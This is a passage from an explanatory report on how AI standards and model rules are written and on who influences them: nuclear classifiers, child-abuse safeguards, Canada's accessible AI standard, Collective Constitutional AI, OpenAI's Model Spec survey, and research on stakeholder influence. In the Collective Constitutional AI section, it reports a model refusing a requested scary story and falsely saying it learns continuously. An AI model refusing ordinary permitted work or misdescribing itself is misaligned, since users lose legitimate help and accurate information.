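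Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could use it, but its announcement did not name any that had adopted it. Anthropic did not publish figures for false alarms in real use, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were a small problem.

The partnership also depended on good relations between the company and the government. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Although the dispute was about military uses of Claude, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Anthropic could presumably keep running a classifier it had already built, but it would need the agency's help to update the list of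 warning signs.

### Child sexual abuse material

Child protection specialists have long kept lists of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known abuse images. Companies can find illegal images by comparing their own files with these lists, so the images themselves don't have to be shared. In "Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models" (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashes and other methods to examine LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. Outside specialists confirmed that it contained more than 1,000 abuse images.

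Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, worked with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and AI companies on principles for preventing such abuse. Their public paper, "Safety by Design for Generative AI" (2024), covers the development, release and maintenance of AI models. Under its principles, developers should, for example, keep abuse material out of training data, and platforms that host models should deal with those that can produce it.

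Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to the principles in April 2024. This is clearer evidence of adoption than there is for NIST's draft or the Forum's briefs. But the commitments are voluntary, and they do not show that the companies' safeguards work.

Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse images is legally difficult because a tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed a crime. NIST's draft guidance suggests using indirect evidence instead, such as whether the model can generate explicit videos of adults. This evidence is only partial. A model that can generate those videos may still effectively block abuse images of children, or its safeguards may fail in ways an indirect test would miss.

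In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this purpose. The government also planned to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design precautions against leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing.

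The amendment would allow testing but not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted to make testing mandatory for developers. Permission is most useful to companies that already want to check their safeguards, but the models most likely to produce abuse images may come from developers who don't want to.

### Who can check a secret decision?

Secrecy makes it harder to correct an expert's mistake. If NNSA's list treated some ordinary questions about reactors as suspicious, engineering students might find the chatbot less useful, but their professors could not read the list and explain the error. If a committee published a similar rule, it would probably hear from those professors during the comment period.

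The risk is greater if one agency both writes a secret test and decides who has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of a June 2026 executive order on AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency has authority over both the classified standard and the final decision about which models meet it, and nobody outside the process has the information to catch a mistake.

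The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with relevant expertise, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would take more time, and the public still could not read the tests, but people other than the tests' writers would also check them.

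Government AI institutes can provide a similar check on companies. NIST's draft cites joint pilot studies in which the American and British institutes tested AI models on DNA and protein tasks. Institute staff can examine details that a company would not publish, and they have no product to sell. But they often depend on companies for early access to models. Their governments also set their priorities, so they are better at checking a company's claims than a policy their own government favours.

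Elected representatives can also question these arrangements, although they may learn about them only after they have begun. In August 2026, lawmakers criticised the US administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy as the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Legislators with access to classified information could review such measures without making them public.

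The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about how much secrecy is necessary. Many wanted testers to disclose how they had improved a model's performance before measuring it, for example by giving it extra tools. The experts did not agree enough for the Forum to recommend publication, so it suggested sharing the details only within trusted networks. Some experts also thought companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems reasonable, because a test that finds no danger usually reveals less to an attacker, and the public needs evidence that the test was hard enough.

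### A small pool of experts

Few people understand both AI and weapons, and not all of them can speak freely. According to NIST's draft, some developers may have no access to the expertise they need. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop in Paris with only about 25 experts from government, industry and research. The experts answered questionnaires and then discussed risk limits, research and ways to reduce the dangers. The organisers published a summary in September, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (RAND, 2025).

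A small group can discuss sensitive subjects more safely, but the same people may advise a company, review its tests and then help an agency write its guidance. Agreement among the advice, the review and the guidance would then be weaker evidence than it looked, as with the overlapping medical panels.

Training can enlarge the pool of experts available to consult. In *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026), a nuclear policy specialist describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first participants in a programme that teaches AI to mid-career national security professionals. The participants need enough interactional expertise, in Collins and Evans's sense, to question a machine learning engineer, but they do not need to become one.

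Some experts also have financial ties to the companies. The Forum's panels include its members' employees. Thorn sells detection software to technology companies, and the Internet Watch Foundation gets much of its money from companies' membership fees. As with Google's role in MLCommons, these ties do not make the experts' advice wrong. Charities also need money to maintain lists of abuse images and employ people who can work with them.

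An expert whose income depends on a company may hesitate to recommend delaying a product. NIST's draft advises developers to choose independent testers with no conflicting incentives, and to consider publishing the experts' backgrounds. Developers could also disclose who paid the experts without revealing anything about a weapon. If naming a specialist would create a security risk, an independent reviewer could check for conflicts of interest in private.

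### How far the experts disagree

There is little public evidence about disagreement, partly because the panels rarely publish individual answers. The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much AI helps people with little training. Its members disagreed on whether to set separate thresholds for trained scientists and state programmes, and they had not agreed on what counts as "significant" help.

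There is more agreement about what would reduce the danger. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, reports that experts generally thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. When they assumed measures such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and safeguards on AI models, their forecasts fell close to the level they gave without the new AI capabilities. The summary does not show how widely individual answers varied.

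Researchers can settle some disagreements by testing a model. Work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that AI had already reached some of the capabilities the forecasters had considered.

How much extra help is "significant" is partly a question of values, so a test cannot settle it. Specialists may need to keep the details of an attack secret, but an agency could ask the public how much risk is acceptable without revealing those details.

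## How do affected communities and the general public help write requirements?

Members of an affected community can write requirements themselves, or organisers can ask a sample of the public for its views and turn the answers into rules. Community members helped write Canada's standard on accessible AI and an international standard on Indigenous Peoples' data. Anthropic and OpenAI have surveyed the public to shape the rules for their own models, but neither survey produced a formal standard.

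### Canada's standard on accessible AI

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), numbered CAN-ASC-6.2, sets requirements for organisations that build, buy or use AI. The federal agency works on the principle of "nothing without us". At least 30% of the experts on each of its committees must be people with disabilities and lived experience. Another rule reserves 30% for groups such as Indigenous Peoples, women and visible minorities.

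The AI committee had 17 members, so at least six should have had a disability. Unlike JTC 21, the agency publishes each member's name and employer, but it does not publish how many members had a disability. The list includes people from Adobe, several universities, the European Disability Forum and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. Its headings do not reliably show whose interests members represented, since it puts both disability organizations under "government bodies" and an adviser from Statistics Canada under "business and industry".

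A university research centre prepared the draft that the committee started from, and the centre's director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the committee, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. The lawyer Samuels noted that the public then had two months to comment, from 6 March to 5 May 2025.

Several clauses deal with problems that people with disabilities are well placed to notice. The most distinctive clause concerns "statistical discrimination", the harm that systems built around averages do to people far from the average. For example, a program that scores 1,000 video interviews could misjudge all five applicants with a speech impairment and still be 99.5% accurate if it got everyone else right. Including such speakers in the training data in proportion to their numbers may not help, because those speakers would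 still make up only 0.5% of the examples.

The committee therefore asked for more than representative data. Organisations "shall not" subject people with disabilities to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a person. The alternative must be similar in speed, cost and convenience. An employer often doesn't know which applicants have a disability, so it would probably have to offer every applicant the choice.

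Another clause covers harm that builds up over many small decisions. Suppose someone deals with 20 minor AI systems, such as identity checks and telephone menus. If each system fails a typical user 1% of the time, that user has an 18% chance of at least one failure. The chance rises to 88% for a user with a disability if each system fails them 10% of the time. A law that concentrates on high-risk systems could miss this, because none of the 20 matters much alone. The standard requires each organisation to keep a public registry of harms, reported barriers and contested decisions, including minor ones.

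The standard requires, for example, that blind exam candidates be able to ask for a human supervisor without penalty, because software that tracks eye movements may misjudge them. Deaf people must be able to refuse AI sign language interpretation and have a human interpreter instead. The standard also calls for extra protection of data about disability, because an unusual combination of needs can identify someone even after an organisation has removed their name.

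The standard also requires organisations to set their limits on acceptable risk together with national disability organisations and accessibility specialists. This gives the community a role after the committee has finished its work. The European logging draft leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable.

That role could also overwhelm the community. Organisations must publish a notice when they intend to use any AI system, even one with no apparent effect on people with disabilities, and send it to national disability organisations. A charity with a few staff could receive hundreds of notices from banks, airlines and telecoms companies. The standard requires organisations to pay people with disabilities who test a system, but the clause on risk limits doesn't mention pay.

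An auditor may also find much of the text hard to check. The committee wrote in the introduction that precise technical rules would not suit the variety of disabilities or keep up with changes in AI, and that more detailed guidance would follow. The standard is voluntary for now, but the agency can recommend it to the minister responsible for Canada's accessibility law.

### What participation costs

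Accessibility Standards Canada pays people with disabilities to take part and provides the accommodations they need. It offers accessible comment forms and publishes its standards free in several formats. It also provides summaries in plain language, American Sign Language and Quebec Sign Language, so a deaf person can learn what a standard covers without reading a long technical document in a second language.

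Suppose a committee meets for two hours a month for two years, and a deaf member needs two interpreters at $100 an hour each. The interpreters would cost $9,600. Paying the member $50 an hour for ten hours' work a month would add $12,000, for a total of $21,600. A government agency can afford this for several members, but a small volunteer group probably can't.

An engineer from a large company already receives a salary while sitting on a committee, but a self-employed person with a disability may lose a day's income. Paying some members and not others reduces that difference, even though it may look unfair. Interpreting and accessible documents matter even more, because some people could not take part without them.

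### Indigenous Peoples' data

IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers that publishes standards, approved a project on Indigenous Peoples' data in June 2020. It published the resulting document, IEEE 2890, in November 2025 as a "recommended practice", which advises users but does not bind them. IEEE (2025) describes it as a common set of parameters for provenance, meaning where data came from and how people have used it.

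An archive's records often name the researcher who made a recording and the museum that holds it. Under IEEE 2890, the description should also connect the data to a people and a place and, when appropriate, make it easier to share future benefits, according to Standard.no's *IEEE 2890*. The practice covers historical collections as well as new data, as GIDA's *IEEE Provenance* explains. (GIDA is the Global Indigenous Data Alliance.)

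Suppose a company wants to train a speech model on recordings that an anthropologist made in the 1960s. The speakers may all have died, and the museum may be happy to give permission. An engineer who thought only about personal privacy could easily overlook the need to consult the speakers' nation, because privacy laws mostly protect individuals, whereas many Indigenous Peoples regard some knowledge as belonging to the whole community. With proper provenance records, the company would know which nation to approach.

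Stephanie Russo Carroll, a specialist in Indigenous data rights at the University of Arizona, led the work on the first global standard on Indigenous Peoples' data, according to *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* (Baker, 2025). The Native Nations Institute adds that experts from New York University, Harvard and universities in several countries took part. Local Contexts' *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples’ data* reports that an Indigenous Data Working Group developed the text over several years and that anyone can download it for free.

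A working group like this can't consent on behalf of thousands of peoples. IEEE 2890 partly avoids the problem, because users can see from the data's provenance whom to ask, and each people decides its own answer. The standard may still favour nations that have staff to handle requests. The project took more than five years, which probably suited university researchers better than local leaders with many other duties.

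### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trained its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, an AI model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and the training then makes answers of that kind more likely.

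Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the organisers turned votes into a constitution:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform, where they could choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could add their own statements after 30 votes. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements as examples.
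3. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. This left 275 of the 1,127 that participants had submitted.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by how much both groups agreed with it.
5. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

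The software scored each statement by estimating the share of each of the two groups that agreed with it, then multiplying the two shares. The lowest score among the statements in the constitution was about 0.72. One group had nearly twice as many members as the other, and the invented statements below use the same ratio.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
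|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| C | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |

A and B have the same overall support, but A fails because the smaller group likes it less. The scoring therefore gives that group some protection from being outvoted. However, it protects only groups that the software can detect from their votes. Suppose 50 of the participants are blind and all of them reject C. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, they make up less than 5% of each, and C still passes easily.

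*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is too strong for statements like A, but it fairly describes what happens to C. The number of groups also affects the result. If there were three groups and 86% of each agreed with B, it would score 0.64. Because the organisers ranked the statements, the cut-off would have moved too, but the order could have been different.

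Requiring agreement also removed the hardest questions. Neither a statement that put the common good above individual rights nor one that put individual liberty above collective welfare won enough agreement, so the constitution does not take a side. Some principles that passed are so general that hardly anyone could object to them, such as choosing the response "that has the most good qualities". Guidance is most useful on questions where people disagree, but this method tends to leave those questions to the company or the model.

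### Two models compared

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
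| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The public's constitution did not make the model less able. Its helpfulness score was within the margin of error of that of the model with Anthropic's constitution. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference that was only just statistically significant and means raters would prefer that model about 53% of the time.

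The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which the public's constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not. The new principle may have contributed to this, but Huang and colleagues did not test principles one at a time and had no direct measure of whether the models followed their constitutions. Eight months after their paper appeared, *C3AI* (2025) stated that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow a specific principle.

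Some of the public's principles had side effects. One favoured the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Another favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model said it was designed to learn continuously, whereas the other model correctly said that conversation did not change its knowledge. An engineer reviewing the principles might have spotted this risk, which is a reason to let specialists check the public's wording, provided they show what they changed.

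The model with the public's constitution also gave answers that resembled Americans' political opinions slightly less, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People who want an impartial chatbot may be content with one that does not share their views.

The experiment had a small effect on a real product. Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card (2024) that it had added a disability rights principle from this research to Claude's constitution.

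### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes another exercise that August, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

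OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than propose principles. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have matched 50% of the time. The AI model had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the Model Spec.

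People and the AI model disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would narrow these gaps, using two approaches. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model separately did the same and tested whether its changes increased agreement. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, a concern the automated approach missed. However, a researcher can't read responses from a million people.

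OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise three of the decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
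| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The refusal on political content is defensible because participants judged one answer at a time. A leaflet written for young farmers may look harmless by itself, but the survey did not ask people to consider the danger of someone producing a million such messages, each for a different reader. The company could use the same argument to ignore almost any result it disliked, so the argument is more convincing when the company explains the risk in advance.

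OpenAI soon moved closer to what participants wanted on erotica. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported in October that the company would allow it for adults and that its chief executive had defended the decision against critics. This is weak evidence of the public's influence, because OpenAI had favoured allowing it before the survey.

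OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still lists collective alignment among the ways the company gathers feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. In 2025, the company warned that public input was less likely to change the highest-authority rules, which users and developers cannot override.

### Who is missing from the samples

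Anthropic's participants all lived in the United States, which may have affected the principles they produced. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The organisers' first 21 statements included one about respecting non-Western perspectives, but none of the public's 75 principles mentions the subject.

The organisers also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. They used this filter because pilots without it attracted more spam. But the filter excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, including some whose job applications it might rank. The survey company could not balance the sample by race because it did not track race.

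OpenAI's sample was more international, but participants had to read English. It averaged about 37 people per country outside the United States. A sample of 37 Kenyans who read English can show that some Kenyans hold an opinion, but not how common that opinion is in Kenya.

A larger random sample would not solve the problem for small communities. If one person in a thousand uses a speech device, a sample of 1,000 will include about one of them, and that person's opinion will not show in the result of a vote. A committee with reserved places, like the Canadian one, is better for collecting what such people know, but nobody can tell whether six committee members are typical of everyone with a disability, so a random sample is better for finding out what most people would accept.

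### How the organisers' choices shape the answer

Organisers influence the result before anyone votes. At least nine of the 21 example statements that Anthropic's team supplied appear almost word for word in the final constitution, some merged with similar ones. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference because participants contributed so many others. They may be right, since most people would agree that an AI should not endorse torture. Running the process again with different examples would test this.

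The organisers also decide what is relevant. They removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model had no way to do so. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could report a crime today. The public's opinion on this would now be useful, but nobody recorded a vote on the statement.

Asking people about broad principles produces different kinds of answers from asking them about specific examples. Nearly everyone may agree that an AI should be honest and respect privacy, but disagree about what it should tell a parent who asks about a teenager's messages. OpenAI's examples bring out such disagreements, but its staff chose the examples and then inferred the general rule without checking it with the participants. Organisers could combine the two methods by asking people for principles, testing the principles on examples,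 and then checking the wording with the same people.

### Participation-washing

In "Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair or legitimate without giving them real influence. They also pointed out that participation can be exploitative, because people may supply valuable knowledge, often for little or no pay, while the company owns the product and makes the decisions.

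Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, lists reputation among the reasons for public engagement, calling such engagement good "PR" and "an easy win" for technology companies. The surveys also covered only part of what matters to the public. Participants could say how a chatbot should answer, but not whether a company should release it, who should profit or which jobs it should replace.

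One reply is that a company can want good publicity and still learn something. Its motive is weaker evidence than whether outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did. Anthropic's team published the votes, the code and both constitutions. OpenAI published its data and some of the requests it turned down. It is therefore harder to argue that these consultations were only for show than if the companies had just announced that they had "listened to the public".

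Another reply is that an imperfect survey is better than leaving the rules entirely to staff. This is true if the survey adds to other checks, but less so if the company uses it to argue against regulation or an independent review. Huang and colleagues themselves warned that their method could distract from public input into companies' governance.

Organisers can make the charge easier to test by saying in advance which decisions are open and what would make them reject a popular proposal. They could also give participants a say in the final wording. The Canadian committee formally approved its own standard, which is much closer to what Arnstein called partnership than answering a survey is. In both company projects, staff made the final decisions.

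## Does taking part change the result?

Outside comments change the wording of standards and regulations. In one well-documented case, drafters accepted comments from industry, consumer groups and trade unions at similar rates, but industry sent far more. There is much less evidence that outsiders make a standard technically better, persuade more companies to follow it or make the systems it covers safer.

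Outside participants can change a standard's wording without improving the rule, and a better rule can go unused or fail to protect anyone. Suppose a hospital group persuades a committee to require a timestamp whenever a nurse overrides an alarm. The new rule is a technical improvement only if the clocks in the alarm and the patient monitor match. It affects hospitals only if they buy systems that comply, and it protects patients only if someone reads the logs and fixes the faults.

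### Why influence is hard to measure

Membership lists are a poor guide to influence. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) found 218 people on the list of one JTC 21 working group. One expert she interviewed estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all the groups.

Drafts also change for many reasons. The hospital group may take credit if the next draft requires timestamps, even though several countries may have asked for them too, the Commission may have insisted on them, or the editor may have already planned to add them. Nobody can check what the committee would have written without the hospital group.

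A large company can influence a standard without leaving a written trace, because drafters who expect it to object may never propose a strict rule. A charity that asks only for small changes can have most of its requests accepted but still make little difference.

Researchers have several ways to study influence, each with a different weakness:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
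| Comment tracking: check whether each requested change appears in the next draft | Whose requests the drafters met | A comma can count as much as a ban |
| Comparing drafts | How far a text moved, and in which direction | Does not identify who moved it |
| Text reuse: search later drafts for a commenter's phrases | Where some wording probably came from | Misses rephrased ideas, and several groups may share a template |
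| Interviews | Tactics, private bargaining and reasons | People remember selectively and promote their own side |
| Experiments: have similar groups write the same rule with and without outsiders | What participation caused | Hard to arrange for a process that takes years |

Comparing the US Chamber of Commerce's letter with NIST's documentation draft cannot show whether NIST would have made its template flexible without the letter. Anthropic's two-model test came closer to an experiment, but it used lists of principles for a chatbot, which are much quicker to produce than a standard.

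### Two thousand comments on one draft

The most detailed evidence comes from ISO 26000, a 2010 standard on social responsibility. About 300 experts from 54 countries and 33 liaison organisations worked on it in six stakeholder groups. Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, tracked all 2,052 comments on one working draft. They counted a comment as accepted if the next draft followed all or most of it, and as rejected if the next draft followed little or none.

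| Group | Members | Comments | Comments per member | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 7.5 | 27% | 19% |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 6.1 | 30% | 24% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 63 | 264 | 4.2 | 25% | 14% |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 3.6 | 28% | 18% |
| Services, research and others | 77 | 236 | 3.1 | 29% | 20% |
| Government | 67 | 201 | 3.0 | 23% | 19% |

The other comments, more than half of the total, were either partly accepted or did not request a specific change. The table leaves out 429 comments that all the groups or national committees submitted jointly. Drafters accepted only 22% of these, so commenting jointly did not obviously help, although the joint comments may have dealt with harder questions.

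Balzarova and Castka found no significant difference between the groups in how often their comments were accepted. They concluded that industry still had the most influence because it sent the most comments. Industry had a quarter of the members but made 40% of the comments that came from a single group, and it received 40% of the acceptances.

That conclusion treats all comments as equally important, and they clearly weren't. More than half were suggestions for making the text clearer, shorter or more useful. The method also counted a comment as accepted if it supported part of the draft that the next version kept, so a company that successfully asked to keep a clause scored the same as a union that got one rewritten.

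The outcomes of the large disputes were more mixed. Industry wanted to leave out how organisations govern themselves, but non-governmental organisations wanted to include it, and it was included. Industry also wanted the standard to have no connection with legal compliance, but the next draft made respect for the rule of law a fundamental principle. Consumer groups lost on certification, in which an independent body checks that an organisation follows a standard.

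The consumer groups had little chance of winning that argument at the comment stage. ISO had already dropped certification after stakeholders disagreed about it in consultations between 2002 and 2004, and drafters mostly rejected attempts to reopen earlier agreements. Researchers who start counting comments only when a draft appears will miss this kind of early influence.

In an article on petitions that ask US agencies to make rules, Walters (2019) also stressed the importance of the early stage, when officials decide which problems to regulate. He found that these petitions are rarely transformative. The choice of which AI standards to write may matter more to outsiders than any comment period. In JTC 21, for instance, a union could not comment on a draft about workplace surveillance if the boards had postponed the project.

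### Business influence on US regulations

Political scientists have studied comments on US regulations for much longer than comments on AI standards. A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone and then issues a final rule. In "A Bias Towards Business?" (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence grew as the business share of the comments rose.

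The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the ISO 26000 result. Balzarova and Castka measured how often each group's requests succeeded, whereas Yackee and Yackee measured influence over the final rule's content. A charity could win a third of its requests for clearer wording without affecting how strict the rule was. The difference could also be real, since ISO set up its working group to represent six interests, while US agencies do not balance their commenters.

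Later research found a similar pattern in private meetings. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews important rules before agencies publish them, and outside groups can ask to meet its staff. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules discussed in a meeting were 29% more likely to change. The center campaigns for stronger regulation. The 29% figure does not prove that the meetings caused the changes, because people are more likely to request a meeting about a controversial rule.

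Haeder and Yackee tried to allow for this in "Influence and the Administrative Process" (2015), which covered more than 1,500 rules. They also found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Changes were more likely when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Other researchers have found ways non-business groups can succeed. In the podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Grossmann interviewed the political scientist Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups and can respond to useful comments from diverse coalitions. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, but members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by businesses and other private interests.

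A powerful ally may matter in Europe too. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry had opposed JTC 21's general framework for trustworthy AI and that the Commission's support helped it survive. Outsiders with fewer staff than companies may therefore achieve more by persuading the Commission than by submitting more comments.

These American findings are only a rough guide to AI standards. Courts can strike down a US regulation if the agency ignored an important comment, so agencies have a reason to answer well-argued objections. People usually can't sue NIST over the wording of a voluntary framework. The companies also often help draft standards as members of the committees that write them.

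### What JTC 21's experts described

Gornet joined the French standards body and one of JTC 21's working groups, and interviewed 16 of the committee's experts between April and October 2024. They included academics, consumer representatives, public officials and employees of small and very large companies.

Experts from large companies often work in teams. A standards specialist follows the procedure, engineers supply technical proposals, and colleagues in other countries can support the same position through different national bodies. One interviewee said that seven people from different countries objected within ten seconds of a proposal, and that all seven worked for the same company under the same team leader. A committee that looks only at nationality would count this as opposition from several countries. Other interviewees described similar behaviour.

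Academics and civil society experts usually had less support and were often frustrated. Universities reward published research, but standards do not name their authors, and one academic thought the work was putting some careers at risk. An expert who ran a small company spent 300 hours a year on one working group. Several interviewees complained about acronyms and unwritten drafting rules, which newcomers had to learn without help.

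Small participants could still be influential if they started early. The small-company expert said that writing a standard on a new subject had changed the firm's balance of power with large companies, which now came to it for advice. A charity, however, can't usually sell advice to pay for the time it spends on standards.

Interviews can uncover tactics that would never appear in a comment table, but they are weaker evidence of how often companies use these tactics or whether the tactics work. Ten of the 16 interviewees had joined through France, and Gornet thought most interviewees had used the interviews to defend their positions. Employees of the largest companies told her they brought practical knowledge the committee needed, and some experts from outside those companies agreed. She finished the interviews before CEN and CENELEC created small drafting groups in October 2025, so the interviews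 cannot show whether those groups made the teams more or less powerful.

### Do more participants make a standard vaguer?

Taking part may change the result, because a precise limit, such as a maximum error rate, is less likely to survive when more groups can block it. If each group on a committee independently has a 5% chance of blocking the limit, it has a 74% chance of surviving with six groups and a 36% chance with twenty. The committee can avoid a block by replacing the number with "an appropriate level".

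ISO 26000 seems to fit this argument. Its drafters wanted to satisfy six groups and produced broad guidance that organisations cannot be certified against. Balzarova and Castka urged policymakers to be cautious about supporting such standards, because it was unclear whether the standards could change what organisations do. FUTURE-AI also replaced some specific advice with more general wording so that the medical experts writing it could agree.

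But Gornet's interviewees often blamed vague text on large companies, whose place on the committee nobody disputes. According to experts from universities, consumer groups and small firms, these companies removed key terms, opposed technical measures and argued that the field was too immature for precise rules. One academic pointed to the international standard on AI terms, which defines performance as a "measurable result". Small firms often preferred detailed instructions because they could not afford to work out their own way to comply.

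Outsiders also disagreed among themselves. Academic computer scientists tended to want as much technical detail as possible. Some civil society experts preferred rules on documentation and transparency, because they did not want a private committee to decide how much harm to fundamental rights was acceptable. That preference can lead to the same general text that a company wants for different reasons. Adding participants could therefore make a standard more precise or vaguer, depending on who joins.

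The scope of the document may matter more than the number of participants. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, and Fairtrade both brought together campaigners and companies and produced standards that auditors can check compliance with. Their standards cover particular products, whereas ISO 26000 covers the social responsibility of every kind of organisation. The two organisations also began with fewer participants, who had already agreed on a purpose, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of scope from that of numbers.

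Gornet likewise attributes much of the vagueness of AI standards to their broad scope. A single error limit cannot suit a hiring program, a medical scanner and a border control system. She recommends writing more standards for particular sectors, because their drafters would know enough about the setting to be precise. This would also suit domain experts, although a company that sells to many sectors would have more standards to follow.

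### Quality, adoption and safety

Researchers could measure technical quality by giving engineers and auditors two versions of a clause, one written with outsiders' help and one without. If ten auditors inspected the same system, more of them would reach the same conclusion with the better clause, and they would find more of the faults the researchers had planted. Tracking which comments drafters accept cannot replace this test, because drafters can accept a bad suggestion.

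The evidence on quality is indirect. Anthropic's two-model test gave mixed results. In ISO 26000, consumer groups did well in the section on consumer issues, and labour groups did well on labour issues. The drafters may have recognised real expertise, or they may have let each group manage its own section.

A case from climate policy suggests that wider participation may help a standard get adopted. ISO developed its standards on greenhouse gas emissions in existing committees, which critics had accused of involving too few stakeholders. Balzarova and Castka noted that fewer organisations took up these standards than other ISO standards or rival greenhouse gas standards. But more than twenty voluntary greenhouse gas standards were in use, and organisations may have chosen between them based on cost or what their customers wanted. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code also shows that involving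 the companies that must follow a text does not guarantee they will adopt it.

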